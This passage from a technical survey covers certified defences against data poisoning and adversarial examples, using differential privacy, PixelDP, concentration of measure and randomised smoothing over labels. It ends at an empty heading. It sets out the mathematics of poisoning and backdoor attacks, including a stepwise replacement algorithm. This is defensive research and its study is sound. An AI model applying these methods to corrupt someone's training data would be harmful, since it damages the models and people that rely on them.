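$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

for all neighbouring datasets $D$ and $D'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs. Here $\varepsilon$ is a privacy parameter and not the radius of a norm ball. When $\delta = 0$, the guarantee is *pure* $\varepsilon$-privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, replacing one record can then multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.11, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ by at most 2.72.

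The simplest private method adds noise to an ordinary result. Suppose someone wants to publish the mean of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. Replacing one number moves the mean by at most 0.001. Laplace noise has a density that falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. At a scale of $0.001/\varepsilon$, shifting the noise by 0.001 changes its density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so the published mean is $\varepsilon$-private. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the scale is 0.01, so the published mean is usually off by about 0.01. This works only because the numbers have known limits. The mean learner in the first section accepted the record 33 and could have accepted 33 million, so no fixed amount of noise would make it private without first clipping the inputs.

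*Group privacy* extends the guarantee to several records. If $D'$ differs from $D$ in $k$ records, one can get from one to the other in $k$ steps, replacing one record at a time. Under pure privacy, each step multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S].$$

Some authors define neighbouring datasets as those that differ by adding or removing one record. Under that definition, replacing a record takes two steps, so the same $\varepsilon$ covers only half as many replacements.

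### A certificate for one prediction

Group privacy gives a pointwise certificate almost for free. Take a two-class problem and a test input $x$. Because the learner is random, so is its prediction. Suppose that training on $D$ gives the right class with probability $p$ and the wrong one with probability $1 - p$. After $k$ replacements, the probability of the wrong class is at most $e^{k\varepsilon}(1-p)$, which stays below one half as long as

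$$k < \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ the logarithm is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, so the certificate covers 23 records at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 2 records at $\varepsilon = 1$. These numbers grow slowly as predictions become more confident. Raising $p$ to 0.99 increases them to 39 and 3.

To match the definition of training-set robustness, $F(D, x)$ must be the more probable class, which replacements within the bound cannot change. A single training run may produce a model that predicts the other class. After 23 replacements, the wrong class could have a probability of 49.9%, and a single model would then be wrong almost half the time. Using the certificate properly therefore requires training many models to estimate $p$ and taking a majority vote. Releasing all those models would weaken the privacy of the people in the data, but the certificate would still hold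 because it concerns the distribution of a single run.

The noise also has to stay hidden from the adversary until the data are fixed, so the guarantee holds only against the weaker of the two adversaries that Gao and colleagues consider.

A small $\delta$ has little effect on the certificate. Over the same $k$ steps, it adds $\delta\,(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$ to the probability of the wrong class, and with $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the certificate at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ still covers 23 records.

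### How privacy differs from statistical robustness

Differential privacy and robustness both limit the effect of changed records. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) points out that privacy is stricter in two respects but usually covers fewer records.

Robust and private estimators differ most visibly in how many changed records they can handle. A robust estimator often tolerates a constant fraction of bad data, while a private one protects against a change to a single record. Group privacy extends this protection to $k$ changed records, but the guarantee weakens by a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, which becomes large once $k$ exceeds roughly $1/\varepsilon$. With 10,000 records and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that limit is about ten records, whereas the median can tolerate thousands.

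Differential privacy has to hold around every possible dataset, while robustness only has to hold around typical samples from a well-behaved distribution. For example, if 501 records are 1 and 500 are 0, the median is 1, and replacing a single 1 with a 0 changes it to 0. Such a dataset would practically never come from a normal distribution, so it doesn't count against the median's robustness, but it does show that the median isn't private.

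The two notions also measure closeness differently. A robust estimate may move a little, while a private learner must keep the whole probability distribution of its output nearly the same. Suppose replacing one record moves the median of a large sample from 2.0013 to 2.0014. That change is small enough for robustness, but an observer who knew every other record could use the exact median to tell the two datasets apart with certainty.

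### Converting one into the other

A private estimator is automatically somewhat robust. The proof is the same as for the certificate, with "wrong class" replaced by "error larger than $\alpha$". Suppose an estimator with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ has a 0.1% probability of an error above $\alpha$. Replacing 23 records raises this probability to at most 1%. Dwork and Lei noticed this connection in 2009. Georgiev and Hopkins later observed that a private estimator with an extremely small failure probability can withstand a constant fraction of bad records.

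The opposite conversion takes more work, because a robust estimator is usually deterministic. Asi and colleagues start from a count. For each possible output $t$, let $\mathrm{len}(D; t)$ be the smallest number of records in $D$ that would have to be replaced to make the robust estimator return $t$. Their private estimator then picks $t$ at random, with probability proportional to

$$e^{-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{len}(D;\,t)/2}.$$

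Replacing one record changes every count by at most 1, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon/2}$. Dividing the weights by their sum gives the probabilities, and the sum also changes by at most this factor. Each probability therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as differential privacy requires.

For example, suppose five records have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the possible outputs are the same five numbers. The median is 3. Changing it to 2 or 4 takes one replacement, and changing it to 1 or 5 takes two. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the weights are 1 for the median, 0.61 for each of its neighbours and 0.37 for each of the extremes, so the private estimator returns 3 only 34% of the time. If there are instead 201 records at each value, changing the median to 4 takes 101 replacements, so the weight of 4 is about $10^{-22}$, and the private estimator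 returns 3 almost every time. Privacy reduces accuracy less when it takes more replacements to move the robust estimator.

For continuous estimates, Asi and colleagues slightly smooth the counts and prove that the private estimator's error is at most four times the robust one's, provided that the robust one withstands about

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\Big(d \ln\big(\tfrac{R}{\alpha_0}+1\big) + \ln\tfrac{1}{q}\Big)$$

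replaced records. Here $d$ is the dimension of the estimate, $R$ bounds its size, $\alpha_0$ is the amount of smoothing, and the guarantee fails with a probability of at most $2q$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, $R/\alpha_0 = 1000$ and $q = 0.01$, this is about 46 records in one dimension and about 2,800 in 100 dimensions. In low dimensions the conversions are close enough to optimal that the best private error and the best robust error are essentially the same, if the robust estimator has to withstand about $\log(n)/\varepsilon$ bad records. The method is not practical as it stands, because computing the counts can mean searching over all possible datasets. Hopkins and colleagues found the same conversion independently and made it efficient for some problems.

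Dwork and Lei had already proposed a general conversion in 2009, known as *propose-test-release*. It first proposes a limit on how far the robust estimate could move if a few records changed. It then tests, with some added noise, whether the dataset is safely far from any dataset that would break this limit. If the dataset passes, the method releases the estimate with noise scaled to the limit. Otherwise, it gives no answer. The test extends the privacy guarantee from typical datasets to all datasets. On the dataset with 501 ones and 500 zeros, the method would almost always give no answer. Its error is larger than that of the newer conversion by a factor of about $1/\varepsilon$.

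Asi and colleagues use the same kind of test in a second version of their method. The bound $R$ is unavoidable under pure privacy, because every output, however implausible, must have nonzero probability. If a small $\delta$ is acceptable, the estimator can exclude outputs that would take too many replacements to reach. This truncated estimator isn't private on badly behaved datasets, so the method first counts how many replacements separate the data from the nearest such dataset, adds Laplace noise to this count, and continues only if the noisy count is large enough.

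### PixelDP and the test input

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) apply the definition of differential privacy to a single test input, treating the input as the dataset and its features, such as the pixels of an image, as the records. Two images that differ in one pixel are then neighbouring datasets. If a classifier's output is differentially private with respect to the pixels, changing a few of them cannot change the output's distribution much.

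The earlier calculation for training records also applies to pixels. Suppose a randomised classifier is $\varepsilon$-private for single pixels with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and gives one of two classes an average score of 0.95. Its prediction then stays the same under any change to 23 pixels, which matches the number of training records that could be changed without affecting the private learner's prediction.

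Their method, PixelDP, handles any number of classes and also changes measured by a norm. Let $s_1$ be the highest average score and $s_2$ the second highest. Under pure privacy, an allowed change can lower the top score to no less than $e^{-\varepsilon}s_1$ and raise any other to no more than $e^{\varepsilon}s_2$. The prediction is therefore safe if

$$s_1 > e^{2\varepsilon}s_2.$$

This condition treats the two scores as if they could change independently. With two classes, the scores must add up to 1, so the condition is stricter than necessary and certifies 14 pixels in the example instead of 23. For norms, the neighbours are all inputs within a given distance, and doubling the distance doubles $\varepsilon$.

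Lecuyer and colleagues make a neural network private in this sense by adding noise to the image itself or to the output of an early layer. The amount of noise depends on how strongly the layers before it can magnify a change in the input. The layers after the noise need no analysis, because further computation on a private result cannot make it less private. They could therefore certify much larger networks than earlier methods could. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, they trained a small noisy network to reproduce its input and put it in front of an existing classifier.

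Averaging over the noise requires running the trained network a few hundred times for each input. The corresponding step for a training-set certificate requires training hundreds of models.

On ImageNet, PixelDP had a certified accuracy of 60% against changes with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A change of this size is tiny, equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by a tenth of its range. The noise reduced ordinary accuracy from 77.5% to 69%. Later work on randomised smoothing, which also averages predictions over noise, certified robustness to larger changes.

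PixelDP gives no protection against poisoning, since the training records can still affect the model without limit. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) notes this and combines a PixelDP-style certificate with private training. (Certificates that use privacy to cover both kinds of change at once come up again with backdoors.)

Other defences for test inputs can make a model's training data less private. Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, explain that adversarial training forces the model to keep its predictions constant in a small area around each training record, which gives individual records more influence and makes membership inference easier. They cite experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which robustly trained networks had higher privacy risks than an ordinary one. It is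 not yet known whether this conflict is unavoidable. For poisoning, they see privacy and robustness as supporting each other, because both require that a few training records have little influence.

### Private learners under attack

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a general limit on poisoning. Let $J(D)$ be the average of some non-negative cost that the attacker wants to make small, such as the loss on labels of the attacker's choosing. If the learner is $\varepsilon$-private and the attacker changes $k$ records, then

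$$J(D') \ge e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D).$$

To halve the cost at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the attacker has to change at least 7 records, since $\ln 2/0.1 \approx 6.93$. Unlike PixelDP, this defence needs randomness only during training, so the finished model can be deterministic.

Ma and colleagues also built an attack to see how close it could get to the limit. They tested it on a private form of logistic regression with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, trained on an artificial dataset of 317 points. The attacker wanted the learner to adopt a different dividing line. The attacker's loss, which it tries to minimize, was 0.49 after changing 10 points and 0.32 after changing all 317, although the theoretical limit for 317 changes is practically zero. They suggest that either the attack was too weak or the limit, which relies only on the learner being private, is too pessimistic.

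*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos, Vos and colleagues, 2023) applied the limit to small decision trees. In one experiment, trees trained on 11,200 images had to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. The attacker added copies of zeros, each with a small pattern in the corner and the label 1, to try to make the trees classify any zero with this pattern as a one. The table shows the results for up to 112 added images, or 1% of the training set. The proven limits in the last column follow from the theorem, and would be higher if the tree misclassified some zeros with the pattern even without poisoning.

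| Tree | Accuracy on clean data | Measured success of the backdoor | Proven limit with 112 added images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | almost 100%, even with 0.01% poisoned | none |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 95.1% | under 20% on average | over 99.9% |
| Private, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ | 77.7% | under 20% on average | at least 67% |

The tree with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ resisted the attack with a moderate loss of accuracy, but with 112 added images the theorem guarantees practically nothing about it. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 gives a meaningful limit, but the tree then gets more than one in five predictions wrong on a task that is easy for an ordinary tree. The measured rates come from one attack, and a better one might do more damage.

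The guarantees on ordinary tabular data were also modest. On a dataset of telescope observations with two equally common classes, an ordinary tree was 78.1% accurate. The private tree with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ was 58.5% accurate, and its guaranteed accuracy was 52.9% when 0.1% of the records were poisoned. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, accuracy rose to 65.4%, but the guarantee fell to 24.1%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The guarantee depends on the number of poisoned records, so the same percentage is much harder to withstand in a large dataset. On Higgs, a far larger particle physics dataset, the guarantee at 0.1% poisoning was zero for both values of $\varepsilon$.

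Some of this weakness comes from how Vos and colleagues apply the theorem. They multiply the accuracy by $e^{-k\varepsilon}$, which gives a loose bound when a model is rarely wrong. For the digit tree with 95.1% accuracy and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this guarantees only 35% accuracy with ten poisoned records. The theorem also holds for the error rate, which ten poisoned records can multiply by at most $e$, from 4.9% to 13.3%. This guarantees 86.7% accuracy. But with 30 poisoned records, less than 0.3% of the training set, neither calculation guarantees even 5% accuracy.

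## One concentration theorem for both kinds of attack

A privacy certificate gives a number of changed records that a learner can withstand. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018; published at AAAI 2019), Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody studied the opposite question of how many changes are always enough for an attack to succeed. They used the same theorem from probability theory for both test inputs and training sets. If a model misclassifies even a small share of inputs, an adversary can turn almost any input into a misclassified one by changing relatively few of its features. Similarly, if a learner occasionally produces a bad model from clean data, an adversary can make it do so almost every time by replacing relatively few training records. The substitutes can all have correct labels. Both results assume that the features, or the records, are independent of each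 other.

### Concentration of measure

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin 10,000 times. About half of all possible sequences have at most 5,000 heads. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so 99% of all sequences have at most 5,116. Changing up to 116 heads to tails is therefore enough to bring any of these sequences down to 5,000 heads or fewer. By comparison, two random sequences typically differ in about 5,000 places.

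Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that isn't too improbable is close to almost every point. The set can follow any rule, however complicated, not just a simple one like "at most 5,000 heads".

Mahloujifar and colleagues use a version that Michel Talagrand gave in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1995). A *product space* consists of lists of $n$ coordinates that are independent of each other. Each coordinate can be a coin toss, a pixel or an entire training record. Let $S$ be a set of such lists, and let $S_b$ contain every list within Hamming distance $b$ of $S$. Then

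$$P(S_b) \ge 1 - \frac{e^{-b^2/n}}{P(S)}.$$

For the coin tosses, $n$ is 10,000 and $P(S)$ is about one half, so the lemma guarantees that 99% of sequences are within 231 changes of $S$. The true number for this set is 116. The lemma's bound is larger because it has to hold for every set with the same probability.

### Two ways to use the lemma

**Test inputs.** Take a trained model with an error rate of $\delta$, and let $S$ be the set of inputs that it misclassifies, so $P(S) = \delta$. An adversary who can change $b$ coordinates succeeds on every input in $S_b$. The model therefore remains correct on at most a share $e^{-b^2/n}/\delta$ of inputs. Setting this share equal to a small number $\gamma$ and solving for $b$ gives

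$$b = \sqrt{-\ln(\delta\gamma)\cdot n}.$$

A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 coordinates. With $\delta = \gamma = 0.01$, $-\ln(\delta\gamma)$ is about 9.21 and $b$ is about 85. If the pixels were independent, changing 85 of them would be enough to reduce the model's accuracy from 99% to at most 1%.

The adversary may change each of these pixels by any amount, so the altered input can lie outside the small norm ball from the first section. Mahloujifar and colleagues also define success differently, by comparing the prediction with the true label of the altered input. An adversary who turns a 3 into a genuine 8 therefore fails if the model recognises the 8.

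**Training sets.** Now the coordinates are the $m$ training records. Take a deterministic learner and one test input $x$, and let $S$ be the set of training sets that produce a model that gets $x$ wrong. Here $\delta$ is the probability that training on clean random data produces such a model. The adversary looks at the training set and checks whether any member of $S$ is within $b$ replacements. If so, the adversary switches to it, and otherwise leaves the data alone. By the same calculation as before, the model gets $x$ right with a probability of at most $\gamma$ if the budget is

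$$b = \sqrt{-\ln(\delta\gamma)\cdot m}.$$

The table shows this budget for $\gamma = 0.01$ and two values of $\delta$.

| Coordinates | $\delta = 0.01$ | $\delta = 10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 784 pixels | 85 (10.8%) | 159 (20.3%) |
| 10,000 records | 304 (3.0%) | 568 (5.7%) |
| 1,000,000 records | 3,035 (0.3%) | 5,678 (0.6%) |

If the training set has a hundred times as many records, the adversary has to replace only ten times as many. Earlier attacks by members of the same group needed to replace a number of records proportional to $m$.

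The adversary never needs a wrong label, because the lemma applies to lists of inputs and each input comes with its true label. Every training set in $S$ is correctly labelled, and the ordinary data source could have produced it by chance. Checking the records one by one would not reveal the attack, just as it would not have revealed the record 33 in the first section.

An invented example shows why so few replacements are enough. Suppose each of 10,000 records comes from city A or city B with equal probability, and the learner gets $x$ wrong if at least 5,117 records come from city A. This happens on about 1% of clean training sets. A typical training set has about 5,000 records from city A, so the adversary has to replace about 117 city B records with genuine city A records. For 99% of training sets, 233 replacements are enough. The adversary only has to reproduce the chance variation that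 sometimes makes the learner fail anyway, and with $m$ independent records, chance typically shifts totals by an amount of order $\sqrt{m}$.

If only the average number of replacements matters, the adversary can succeed every time with an average of at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)\cdot m}$$

replacements, or about 152 for 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.01$. The proof looks at the Hamming distance from a random training set to $S$. Replacing one record changes this distance by at most 1. According to a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality, such a quantity falls $a$ or more below its mean with a probability of at most $e^{-2a^2/m}$. The distance is 0 with probability $\delta$, because that is the probability of already being in $S$. If the mean distance is $a$, then $\delta \le e^{-2a^2/m}$, which gives the bound. In the example with the two cities, the average is about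 117.

The "bad" outcome can be any property of the model, such as a high overall error rate or approving a particular loan. For a learner that makes random choices, it can be a property of the whole distribution of models, such as getting $x$ wrong more than half the time.

### Other distances on the test side

Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a version for test inputs that holds for any distance, as long as the space is concentrated. Let $\alpha(b)$ be the largest share of inputs that can be farther than $b$ from a set containing at least half of all inputs. If the model's error rate $\delta$ is greater than $\alpha(b_1)$, then more than half of all inputs are within $b_1$ of a misclassified one.

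To see why, suppose that at least half of the inputs were farther away than that. By the definition of $\alpha$, more than $1-\delta$ of all inputs would then be within $b_1$ of this distant half. At least one of these would be misclassified, which contradicts the assumption that the distant half is more than $b_1$ from every misclassified input. The adversary can therefore reach an error from more than half of all inputs with a budget of $b_1$, and from all but a share $\alpha(b_2)$ with a budget of $b_1 + b_2$.

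This argument covers many new cases, as well as points on a sphere and normally distributed inputs, for which other researchers had already proved similar results. On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the required distance is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Because the argument is more general, its bound is weaker for product spaces. For the 784 independent pixels, the two-step argument gives a budget of 130 instead of 85.

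### A higher chance of failure, not a larger error

The theorem concerns the probability of a bad outcome, not its severity. Suppose a learner's error rate stays below 2% on 99% of clean training sets of 10,000 records. With 304 replacements, an adversary can make the error rate 2% or more on at least 99% of clean sets, but that rate might be only 2.1%.

The theorem therefore does not contradict the guarantees of robust statistics. For example, the median of 10,000 clean records from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 is above 0.03 a little less than 1% of the time. An adversary who replaces about 240 records can push the median above 0.03 on 99% of samples, but may move it only just past 0.03. That error is negligible for someone estimating the mean, although it could flip a decision with a threshold at 0.03.

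### Independent records and dependent pixels

Learning theory usually assumes that training records are independent draws from the same source. Training sets then form a product space in which each record is a single coordinate, no matter how complicated the record is. The pixels within a training image, for example, can depend on each other in any way.

Real training data often violate this independence assumption, for example when a news story appears alongside its syndicated copies. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extends the result to records that depend on earlier ones. In that setting, replacing a record also changes which records are likely to come next. This could describe data that arrive over time, where later contributors respond to what is already there, but not someone altering a finished dataset.

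For attacks on test inputs, the product-space result requires the pixels of a single image to be independent, but adjacent pixels in natural images tend to have similar colours. As an extreme example, suppose 1% of all images are completely black, the rest are completely white, and a model misclassifies exactly the black ones. The bound of 85 doesn't apply because the pixels aren't independent, and an adversary would have to change all 784 pixels of a white image to reach a misclassified image that actually occurs.

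Natural images are somewhere between this case and random noise. Mahloujifar and colleagues left open whether natural images are concentrated. They mention an indirect argument by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, which assumes that a smooth function generates images from normally distributed noise. A small change to the noise would then change the image only slightly, so attacks on the noise might carry over to images. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues later developed a way to estimate concentration from a dataset and applied it to several image benchmarks. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that such impossibility results can be too general for natural data, and point out that people are quite robust at visual tasks.

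The theorem is therefore a stronger argument about training data than about images, although most research on adversarial examples concerns images.

### Finding the altered training set

The original theorem proves only that a bad training set exists nearby. Finding it could still be infeasible, since there are too many possible replacements to try them all. Cryptography relies on problems like this, whose solutions exist but can't be computed in a reasonable time. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, asked whether this kind of difficulty could also protect learners.

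Their answer was largely negative. They found attacks on both test inputs and training data that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The training-side attack replaces an average of at most

$$\frac{2}{\delta}\sqrt{m\ln(2/\gamma)}$$

records. For 10,000 records and $\gamma = 0.01$, this is about 921 if clean training fails half the time. But if it fails 1% of the time, the formula gives about 46,000, which is more than the number of records and therefore says nothing.

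Etesami and colleagues closed this gap with a polynomial-time attack that needs only a constant multiple of the original budget. Both attacks go through the records in order and track the probability $q$ that training will produce a bad model if the records so far stay as they are and all later ones are fresh random draws. The adversary can estimate $q$ by repeatedly drawing the later records, training on each completed set and counting the bad models. The value of $q$ starts at $\delta$ and is either 0 or 1 after the last record.

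Etesami and colleagues choose a small number $\lambda$ and apply three rules to each record:

1. If the best possible replacement would multiply $q$ by at least $e^\lambda$, the adversary makes it.
2. Otherwise, if keeping the record would divide $q$ by at least $e^\lambda$, the adversary also makes the best replacement.
3. In all other cases, the adversary keeps the record.

If the adversary knows $q$ exactly, these rules never let $q$ drop to 0, so it must end at 1. The attack of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody uses differences in $q$ instead of ratios. If $q$ starts at 0.01, a drop of only 0.01 brings it to 0 and ends any chance of success. Avoiding such drops requires a very low threshold, which leads to too many replacements.

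The number of replacements follows from the logarithm of $q$, which has to rise by $\ln(1/\delta)$ in total. Each replacement adds at least $\lambda$, measured under the second rule against keeping the record. Random variation subtracts at most $\lambda^2/2$ per record on average. If $K$ is the expected number of replacements, then

$$\lambda K - \frac{m\lambda^2}{2} \le \ln(1/\delta).$$

The best choice of $\lambda$ is $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/m}$, which gives $K \le \sqrt{2m\ln(1/\delta)}$. For 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.01$, the average is at most 304, twice the 152 for an adversary with unlimited computing power. The bound of 304 matches the earlier budget only because $\delta$ and $\gamma$ were equal in that calculation. In practice, the adversary must estimate $q$ and gives up if $q$ becomes too small to measure, so the attack occasionally fails.

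These attacks don't require the adversary to know the later records, whereas the original attack needed the complete training set. But they require many training runs. Estimating a probability of 1% might take 1,000 runs, so doing this once for each of 10,000 records would take ten million, even before trying any replacements. That is possible for a very simple learner but not for a large neural network. An adversary who perturbs test inputs only has to run a finished model, but needs the true labels of many random inputs.

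Simpler searches don't work. In the two-city example, swapping 304 randomly chosen records for records from the other city typically changes the count for city A by only about 17. Etesami and colleagues prove that an efficient method also has to test training sets far from the original, even though it is searching for one nearby.

### Learners that almost never fail

The budget depends on the failure probability $\delta$ only through its logarithm. Reducing $\delta$ from 1% to one in a trillion less than doubles the number of replacements in the table. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that standard learning guarantees usually give a failure probability that shrinks like a power of $1/m$. At that rate, the budget stays close to $\sqrt{m}$.

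The budget becomes proportional to $m$ if $\delta$ is exponentially small in $m$. With $\delta = e^{-cm}$ for some constant $c$, $-\ln\delta$ equals $cm$, and the budget is about $\sqrt{c}\cdot m$. For $c = 0.01$, the adversary may have to replace 10% of the records, however large the training set is. Learners with such small failure probabilities are easy to construct. If the learner in the example failed only when at least 60% of the 10,000 records came from city A, its failure probability on clean data would be about $10^{-89}$. An adversary would then need 1,116 replacements to succeed on 99% of training sets, and the theorem gives a budget of 1,448. An adversary who controls more than a tenth of the data can be expected to do damage.

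The theorem also implies that a robust learner must be extremely reliable on clean data. Suppose that for half of all training sets of 10,000 examples, a learner still gets $x$ right after the worst possible replacement of 500 examples. Then, when trained on clean data, it gets $x$ wrong with probability at most $2e^{-25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-11}$.

This explains how Gao and colleagues could find that learning remains possible when the budget grows more slowly than $m$. Their measure of success averages over test inputs, so a learner can do well if it is this reliable on all but a small share of them. Voting among models trained on separate parts of the data can achieve such reliability, which is why certified defences based on voting can tolerate many changes. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an attack needs its whole budget. A particular learner may be vulnerable to far fewer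 replacements, and finding out how many requires running attacks and measuring their effect, as has been done with language models.

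## Randomised smoothing over training labels

By 2019, researchers had a good way to certify predictions against changes to the test input, called *randomised smoothing*. It replaces a classifier's prediction with a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) moved the noise from the test input to the training labels. The paper describes the result as the first pointwise certificate against any type of data poisoning.

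### Voting over noisy copies of an input

Smoothing began as PixelDP, whose guarantee came from differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced that guarantee with the best possible one for Gaussian noise. Take any classifier $f$ and add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the input $x$. The smoothed classifier returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to the noisy input. If that class has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, the smoothed prediction stays the same for every input whose $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

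$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $p$. For $p = 0.99$ it is 2.33, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the certified radius is about 1.16.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an adversary moves the input by $\delta$. The whole cloud of noisy copies then moves by $\delta$ too. The classifier that suffers most from this has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with all its errors on the far side. For this classifier, the probability of the original class falls to

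$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \lVert\delta\rVert/\sigma\big).$$

In the example, a move of length 1 lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.63, and a move of length 1.16 lowers it to one half. Since $f$ might be this classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to large neural networks. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognise, so ordinary accuracy fell from 67% with $\sigma = 0.25$ to 44% with $\sigma = 1$.

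For a neural network, $p$ has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image and computed a lower limit for $p$ that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, this limit is only 0.99993, which caps the certified radius at about $3.8\sigma$. The cap matters little for images, where a radius of a few $\sigma$ is useful.

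None of this protects the training data. The attack in *How Robust Are Randomized Smoothing Based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* alters training records to shrink the average certified radius of a whole class.

### Moving the noise to the labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues apply randomised smoothing to the function $F(D, x)$ from the first section, which includes both training and prediction, rather than to a trained classifier. In a two-class problem, they flip each training label independently with probability $q$, train on the noisy labels and predict the class of $x$. The smoothed prediction is the most probable class under these random flips, and $p$ is now the probability of that class. The adversary may change up to $r$ labels but no inputs.

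The certificate compares how different the adversary can make the noisy labels with how different they would have to be to change the vote. The measure of difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. If the adversary changes one label, the noisy version of that label is 1 with probability $q$ instead of $1-q$, or the reverse. This contributes $(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$ to the divergence. Unchanged labels contribute nothing, and because the flips are independent, the contributions add up to

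$$r\,(1-2q)\ln\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

To change the vote, the adversary must lower the winner's probability from $p$ to one half. Training and predicting can't increase the divergence between two distributions of labels, so the labels must differ by at least as much as the two votes do. The divergence between a 50:50 vote and one with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ is

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{p} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-p} = -\tfrac12\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big).$$

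The prediction is therefore safe as long as the first quantity doesn't exceed the second, which means

$$r \le \frac{\ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

With $q = 0.3$, the denominator is −0.678. For $p = 0.99$, the numerator is −3.23, so the certificate covers 4 label flips. For $p = 1 - 10^{-12}$, the numerator is −26.2, so the certificate covers 38.

Flipping labels at random is also differentially private with respect to the labels. Changing one true label changes the probability of any set of noisy labels by a factor of at most $(1-q)/q$, which gives $\varepsilon = 0.85$ at $q = 0.3$. The earlier group privacy calculation certifies 4 flips for $p = 0.99$ and 31 for $p = 1 - 10^{-12}$. The divergence bound therefore improves on this mainly when the vote is very one-sided.

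Neither bound is the best possible. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a slower calculation that finds the exact worst case, as Cohen and colleagues did for Gaussian noise. It certifies about twice as many flips. With $q = 0.3$ and $p = 0.99$, it certifies 7 flips.

### Why sampling is too weak

At $q = 0.3$, each additional certified flip requires $1-p$ to be about half as large, which takes about twice as many samples to prove. Each sample now requires training a new model instead of running a finished one once. If all the models agree, 1,000 of them are enough to certify 5 flips with the same 0.1% chance of error, 100,000 are enough for 12, and about four trillion would be needed for 38.

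Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by restricting the learner. They fit a linear function to the labels 0 and 1 by least squares, and predict class 1 if its value at $x$ is at least one half. This value is a weighted sum of the training labels,

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i y_i,$$

where each weight $\alpha_i$ depends on $x$ and the training inputs but not on any label. Flipping labels at random turns it into a sum of independent random terms. The Chernoff inequality, a standard tool for such sums, limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of one half:

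$$\Pr\Big[\sum_i \alpha_i y_i \le \tfrac12\Big] \le e^{t/2}\prod_i \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-t\alpha_i y_i}\big] \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

A computer can quickly find the $t$ that gives the lowest limit. The calculation takes about as long as ordinary classification and, unlike sampling, cannot give a false certificate.

In the simplest case, 1,000 records all have the label 1 and the same weight, 1/1,000, so the learner predicts the majority label. With $q = 0.3$, the Chernoff inequality limits the probability of the wrong prediction to about $10^{-38}$, and the formula certifies 126 flips. No feasible number of sampled models could establish such a small probability. The certificate is conservative, since it would take about 500 flips to change this prediction.

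The weights must not depend on the labels, which limits what the method can protect. A linear function of raw pixels is a poor image classifier, so the inputs have to be features learned elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues used features from a network trained on the other eight digits to tell handwritten ones from sevens. The certificate covers only the labels of the final linear step and does not apply if an adversary tampered with the data used to learn the features.

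### Results on digits, dogs and fish

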